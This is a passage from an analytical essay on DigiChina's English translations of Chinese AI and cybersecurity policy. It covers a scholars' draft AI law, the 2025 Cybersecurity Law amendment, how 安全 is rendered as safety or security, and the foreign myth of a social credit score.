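Jason Zhou found the approach flexible and pragmatic. He saw the rules on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were starting to worry about similar risks. But he thought the balance between safety and innovation depended on how officials would draw up the negative list, which had not been explained.

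Mingli Shi focused more on the proposed office. Data protection already had overlapping regulators, a problem Chinese officials compare to "nine dragons governing water". Shi argued that a new agency would need real powers of investigation and enforcement, and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs. Otherwise, the new agency could add to the overlap.

Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said companies could fit some of the proposal's duties into their existing compliance work, but others overlapped awkwardly with the privacy law, particularly on who is liable and which assessments to file. Dorwart also knew of no case in which officials had enforced that law's limits on automated decisions, which is a good reason not to judge a Chinese law by its text alone.

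Costigan preferred the proposal to what she called America's "zero-regulation approach" and to open letters from Western technology leaders about distant catastrophes. She expected it to give the party-state, though perhaps not the public, a clearer view of how companies develop AI. She described the items on the negative list as "off-limits", which is too strong, because Article 24 allows them with a permit.

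Qiheng Chen thought the scholars had improved on the generative AI rule by dividing duties between the developers of a model and the companies that build products on it. Chen mainly criticized them for making no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may not be able to afford continuous compliance. Chen also asked what harms AI causes that existing laws could not already handle, since a new regulator's powers should depend on the answer.

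None of the five mentioned that Article 25 requires the head of any organization seeking a permit to be a Chinese citizen. For a foreign company, that requirement could matter more than most of what they discussed.

Webster noted in the introduction that such proposals sometimes shape the official draft and sometimes falter. Scholars drafted a privacy law in 2005, but the effort stalled, and the law that took effect in 2021 kept little of their text. The AI law has followed a similar path so far. Scholars released version 2.0 of their model law in April 2024, as MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported, and have since published *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which keeps the negative list. But by October 2025, work on a single comprehensive law had stalled and officials favored a more flexible framework, according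 to Caixin Global (2025).

Chinese authorities gave mixed signals about AI legislation in 2026. In March the legislature promised only to step up research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Two months later, the State Council promised in its yearly plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in a translation by the National Law Review. That wording could mean one law or several.

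Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the measures that legislators adopted on 6 November 2026, which include ratification of the WAICO agreement but no general AI law. Meanwhile, AI provisions are going into laws on other subjects. In August, legislators reviewed a road traffic bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). This approach looks more like the flexible framework than the scholars' single law.

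### Data exports, security reviews and standards

DigiChina has also followed rules that affect AI companies but aren't about AI. A company that wants to send personal data out of China may need a CAC security assessment, a standard contract or a certification, depending on how much data it sends and how sensitive the data is. Three weeks after DigiChina published its March 2024 report, *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, the CAC exempted many routine and smaller transfers from these requirements. Readers of the report therefore also need *Moving Data, Moving Target*, an October 2024 essay on the overhauled system and its remaining uncertainties.

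Cybersecurity reviews let officials examine whether a product or a company's conduct threatens national security. After the CAC opened a review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, Webster asked in April 2023 whether such reviews would stay narrow or become a way to ban entire companies. That May, the CAC took a middle course, telling operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products but letting other customers continue.

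The CAC had already used a review against a Chinese company, the ride-hailing service Didi, during the government's campaign against big technology companies from 2020 to 2022. In the same period, regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, and fined Alibaba for abusing its market power. In January 2023, Fang and Webster asked in the newsletter whether the "crackdown" was over. By then, the algorithm rule had turned some of the government's concerns into permanent duties by restricting monopolistic conduct and unfair pricing.

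Technical standards matter because an engineer can learn very little from a phrase like "effective measures." TC260's standards for generative AI give companies more definite criteria to test against, and CSET has translated some of this work. Dorwart noticed that the scholars' AI law also deferred to standards in many places, so someone who read only the law would not know everything companies must do.

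Ethics review requirements have also spread from one rule to the next. Companies covered by the algorithm rule must have a system for ethics review, and regulators added the same duty to the final deep synthesis rule after leaving it out of the draft. Jason Zhou could not tell how the science ministry's ethics reviews would fit with the proposed negative list, and that question will arise again if the legislature takes up the list.

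### The Cybersecurity Law has changed

DigiChina's translation of the Cybersecurity Law, the oldest of the three base laws, is the most clearly out of date. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018) gives the original text, which the legislature amended in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives the current version.

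A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data, and to improve ethical norms and risk monitoring. It places no direct duty on companies, so the higher fines are likely to matter more to them. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to protect a network rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for others, with the top amounts reserved for serious consequences. The law also now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas before it covered only attacks on critical infrastructure.

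The amendment also renumbered many articles, so a citation in older commentary may lead to the wrong provision. For example, the old Article 59 on fines is now Article 61. Because the Interim Measures take their penalties from this law, an AI provider that breaks its network security duties can now face a much larger fine, even though the Measures themselves have not changed.

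## How reliable are the translations, and who has relied on them?

A reader can spot an outdated translation by checking its date, but a doubtful choice of words is harder to notice, especially for someone who can't read the Chinese. It therefore matters how fully the translators explain their choices.

DigiChina discloses a fair amount about how it translates. In its *Full Translation* (2017) of the AI plan, the four translators gave their names, accepted responsibility for any errors and published an email address for comments. They put square brackets around words they had added, such as "[China]" where a Chinese sentence had no subject. A footnote explains "Hegaoji", a shortened name for a state project on electronic devices, chips and basic software. For many later translations, DigiChina also links to the Chinese original.

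In October 2018 Webster changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in the plan's name to match DigiChina's other articles. He recorded the change in a dated note with a link to the unedited PDF. The revision was light and left the misspelling "proteciton of privacy" uncorrected.

DigiChina has checked some texts on its site more thoroughly than others. In April 2018 Creemers quickly translated Xinhua's summary of a speech by Xi on cybersecurity. That version is still online as *Xi Jinping’s Speech at the National Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2018), with a warning that DigiChina has not edited or double-checked it. Eight days later, DigiChina published *Translation* (2018), a version of the same summary that Creemers, Triolo and Webster had revised. The titles are nearly identical, so readers have to look for the warning to tell which version was checked.

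### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". People writing about AI in English usually distinguish the two. Safety is mostly about harm that a system causes by accident or through unintended behavior, while security is about attackers, enemies and, for a government, its own stability.

In August 2017 someone posted the analysis by Creemers and colleagues on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes there, followed the link to the full plan, found the passage on overseeing AI awkward and partly wrong, and retranslated it. Dai objected mainly that the translators had written "security" throughout the passage without working out which meaning of the Chinese word fitted.

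| DigiChina | Wei Dai |
|---|---|
| "AI security supervision and evaluation system" | "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" |
| "early warning mechanism of AI security monitoring" | "AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism" |
| "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| "AI security certification" | "AI safety certification" |

Dai kept "security" for national security and cybersecurity, and in one place wrote "safety and security". The new version also fixed some grammar. DigiChina's "application of the supervision of a two-tiered regulatory structure" is close to meaningless, while Dai's wording describes a recognizable policy in which regulators hold designers accountable and then monitor how people apply the system.

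The criticism is fair for that passage, but the translators were inconsistent across the plan. They wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" in the opening chapter, and "safety supervision" only three headings before "security supervision". British and American spellings also alternate, so the four translators probably divided the text and never fully reconciled their vocabulary. Dai's version also has a drawback, because the officials who wrote the plan may well have intended both meanings.

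The word caused a different problem when Xi repeated a phrase and it was translated in two ways. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the first Politburo readout on AI has "secure, reliable, and controllable". For the 2025 session, CSET wrote "safety, reliability, and controllability". Anyone comparing the two English texts might wrongly conclude that Chinese leaders' concern had shifted from security to safety. In a footnote to DigiChina's 2025 Forum, Webster gave the Chinese, quoted the project's earlier translation, and admitted that the right English is "rarely perfect, and varies by context".

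The best argument for sticking to one English word for 安全 comes from DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts from an "AI Security White Paper" written at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. The white paper counts biased training data, unexplainable algorithms and unemployment as 安全 risks, along with threats to the military and the political system. It also lists censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among AI's 安全 applications. "Safety" would be a strange word in the title of a paper that treats censorship as a useful application, but "security" leads English readers to expect a paper about hacking. Even here, the translators switched to "safety" for trials of self-driving cars and service robots.

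CSET decides case by case whether to translate 安全 as "safety" or "security", and explains this in a footnote. Its English version of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), a scholars' draft, requires developers to ensure the "safety" of their products and protect "AI security". This reads well, but the English alone doesn't show that both words translate 安全. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, puts both words in the title of *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which is clumsier but more transparent.

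The choice affects how foreign readers judge whether China worries about the same dangers as they do. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned against assuming that it does. Major Chinese AI companies had signed a pledge in December 2024 on what the English version called "AI safety and security". Singer saw the pledge as a sign of a surprising consensus with foreign developers about safeguards. Colville compared the pledge with a technical standard that 10 of the 17 signatories had helped to write. The standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a set of sample questions sold as a supplement, advocating for human rights can count as a threat to state power.

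Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave only a stock answer about the government's efforts. Alibaba's model recommended some programs but promoted government-sponsored ones as well. A few questions to three chatbots are only an illustration, but together with the standard they are good evidence that Chinese regulators include political control in 安全.

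They don't show that fear of runaway AI is missing. Sheehan has argued that 安全 has begun to take in such risks, and Ding found "value alignment lapses" among the dangers in CAICT's 2025 report. A specific phrase like that is better evidence than the word 安全, and what developers test is better still, though that evidence is less encouraging. Ding pointed out in ChinAI that CAICT's safety benchmark had included an "appeal for power" in April 2024, but an update the following year covered only hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up.

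### "Robot alienation" and "cyber superpower"

DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan gave readers less help with another phrase, "robot alienation", which it listed among the international problems China was to study. When a LessWrong commenter asked what that meant, Dai explained that the Chinese term, 异化, combines characters for "different" and "transform" and usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. Dai guessed that the phrase meant robots developing alien values. The commenter shared a friend's theory that it meant people losing their jobs to robots.

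Dai's reading fits the context slightly better, because "safety supervision" comes right after the phrase and the plan deals with employment elsewhere. But Dai was only guessing, and a translator's note with the Chinese characters would have been more useful here than the one on Hegaoji.

DigiChina's editors explained their translation of 网络强国 (*wǎngluò qiángguó*) much better. This slogan of Xi's literally means something like "strong network country", and DigiChina usually translates it as "cyber superpower". In their *Lexicon* entry, the editors argue that "cyber superpower" conveys the scale of the ambition, and that many uses of the slogan imply that only the United States has that status today. But they acknowledge that Chinese has a separate word for "superpower", and that officials attach *qiángguó* to many other fields, including steel and soccer. They also cite a 2016 commentary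 that referred to Western countries "such as the United States" as 网络强国, which suggests there are several. They considered "cyber great power" perhaps the best alternative, and rejected "strong cyber country" as too weak.

Other translators have made different choices. Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues (2021) preferred the Lexicon's alternative in *China as a "Cyber Great Power"*. The China Media Project's dictionary entry is titled *Strong Cyber Power*. The official English is the mildest. *Redouble Our Efforts to Strengthen Cyber Capabilities* (2025), an extract from Xi's April 2018 speech, uses "a country with strong cyber capabilities". Creemers and the others had translated the same speech with "cyber superpower" and the Chinese characters in brackets.

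"Great power" is probably the better default, given the concessions in the Lexicon entry. The official extract uses milder wording but contains goals missing from DigiChina's text, including "balanced offensive and defensive capabilities" and "full command of cyberspace". The full speech was not public in 2018, as the editors told readers at the time, so the translators had only Xinhua's summary, which left those goals out.

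### Who has used the translations

The US Air Force has made some of the most visible use of DigiChina's work. Its China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted the 2017 plan with permission. On a separate page, *In Their Own Words*, the institute called the project "of great use to the China research community" and linked to nine more translations.

Researchers who advise Congress have used it too. Hoadley and Sayler cited the plan in the second footnote of a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Lin (2026) cited DigiChina's versions of the National Security Law and the Data Security Law in April testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. The think tank American Security Project (2025) linked to the Cybersecurity Law translation in a briefing note on American firms and China's data rules.

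The clearest example from universities is *China AI Strategy*, by DataGovHub at George Washington University. It uses the plan's English text to answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the plan covers personal data and open public data. A mistranslation could change an answer, so the paper depends on the translators much more than one that cites the plan in passing. The academic citations that DigiChina reports are for Creemers's older database, so they provide little information about the project's own translations.

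Some of these readers have old copies. The China Aerospace Studies Institute still introduces the plan as "A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", and Hoadley and Sayler cite it under that name. Even CSET, in 2025, sent readers to New America's copy of the 2018 readout. The difference in title is harmless, but readers with old copies could also miss a correction to the substance.

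This evidence shows that people have used DigiChina's work, but not that the work changed a policy. A footnote shows that the writer needed an English text and found this one, and another competent translation might have served equally well. An official's account of changing a decision after reading DigiChina would be much stronger evidence of influence, as would a bill that followed one of its analyses on a disputed point.

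### The social credit myth

Social credit offers a more direct test, because DigiChina tried to correct a specific mistake, the belief of many people abroad that the Chinese government gave every citizen a score. In *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, a summary of his study of the Chinese documents, Creemers (2018) described a collection of central, local and private schemes with no single system behind them.

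Central departments ran more than a dozen blacklists. The best known was for people who had not complied with court judgments, and it could keep them off planes and limit their access to jobs and loans. A person was either on a list or off it, with no score or algorithmic decision involved. Some local trials used rankings. Alibaba's Sesame Credit also gave scores, but it was a voluntary company program, separate from the government's system. Creemers thought it was one reason so many journalists believed social credit was about scoring.

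Other researchers agreed. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* traces some of the confusion to translation, since the Chinese term for credit reporting often becomes "credit scoring" in English. But MERICS's *China's social credit score* found that the myth persisted, and that even governments that understood the system better still worried about scoring. In September 2026, Nesterenko's *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки*, a report for the Ukrainian television channel 2+2, still described a single system that rates every citizen around the clock.

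So Creemers's correction was sound, but the mistake has persisted for more than eight years since. The article may still have influenced specialists and officials, who are closer to DigiChina's usual audience than television viewers are. But any such influence would be hard to separate from that of other people's work. Creemers thanked four other researchers for their help, including Jeremy Daum, who runs his own translation project.

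### Other projects doing similar work

Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!* describes Daum's project, China Law Translate, as a collaborative site for translation and commentary. Several other organizations do part of what DigiChina does.

| Project | Main work | How it differs from DigiChina |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Translations of technology documents, along with its own research | Has a dedicated translation manager and sometimes hires outside translators; archives the Chinese source |
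| ChinAI | Ding's translations of Chinese writing on AI, with his main takeaways | One person's selection and commentary; readers vote on topics and can help translate |
| China Law Translate | Translations of Chinese law, with commentary | Covers law well beyond technology |
| Carnegie Endowment | Analysis of how Chinese AI policy develops | Focuses on argument and research more than translation |
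| Concordia AI | Analysis of AI safety and governance in China | Works specifically on safety; has also organized translations |

These projects often work together. ChinAI and DigiChina shared a translation of Tan's lecture to China's top legislators, published as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. DigiChina's 2025 Forum combined CSET's translation with comments from specialists at CSET, Carnegie and Concordia AI, among others. This cooperation saves work and spreads expertise, but it also makes DigiChina's own influence harder to isolate.

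CSIS, another Washington think tank, also published its own translation of the same readout, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Comparing versions can be useful even for a short phrase. CSET has Xi calling for an "autonomously controllable" AI system, which an English reader could take to mean a machine that runs itself. Webster explains in a footnote in the Forum that the phrase refers to independence from foreign suppliers and foreign interference.

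### Official texts and actual practice

Even a perfect translation of an official text can mislead readers about what happens in China. Officials choose what to publish, and they don't enforce every rule they write. Someone who read only the companies' safety pledge would not have expected the chatbot answers that Colville got. In DigiChina's 2025 Forum, Toner called the readout "only one brief glimpse" of the party's thinking. The readout's omission of generative AI was not evidence that officials were ignoring the technology.

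The closest DigiChina has come to a reply is Webster's argument, in the interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, that people can still learn a good deal about official thinking from public documents. He also wanted readers to get past caricatures such as "AI arms race" and "cyber authoritarianism", because they tend to make people prejudge the outcome of a huge number of separate developments.

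That is a good answer about intentions, and Doshi and colleagues offer some support for it. They found "cyber great power" in the title of almost every major speech on network strategy that Xi had given to a domestic audience since 2014, but rarely in material for foreigners. If officials are franker at home, translating domestic documents reveals more about their aims than reading official English does. The answer is weaker about results, because readers also need enforcement records and tests of actual products to judge those. But the documents don't always confirm what readers expect or hide something worse. Creemers got a more accurate picture of social credit from them than much of the foreign press had.
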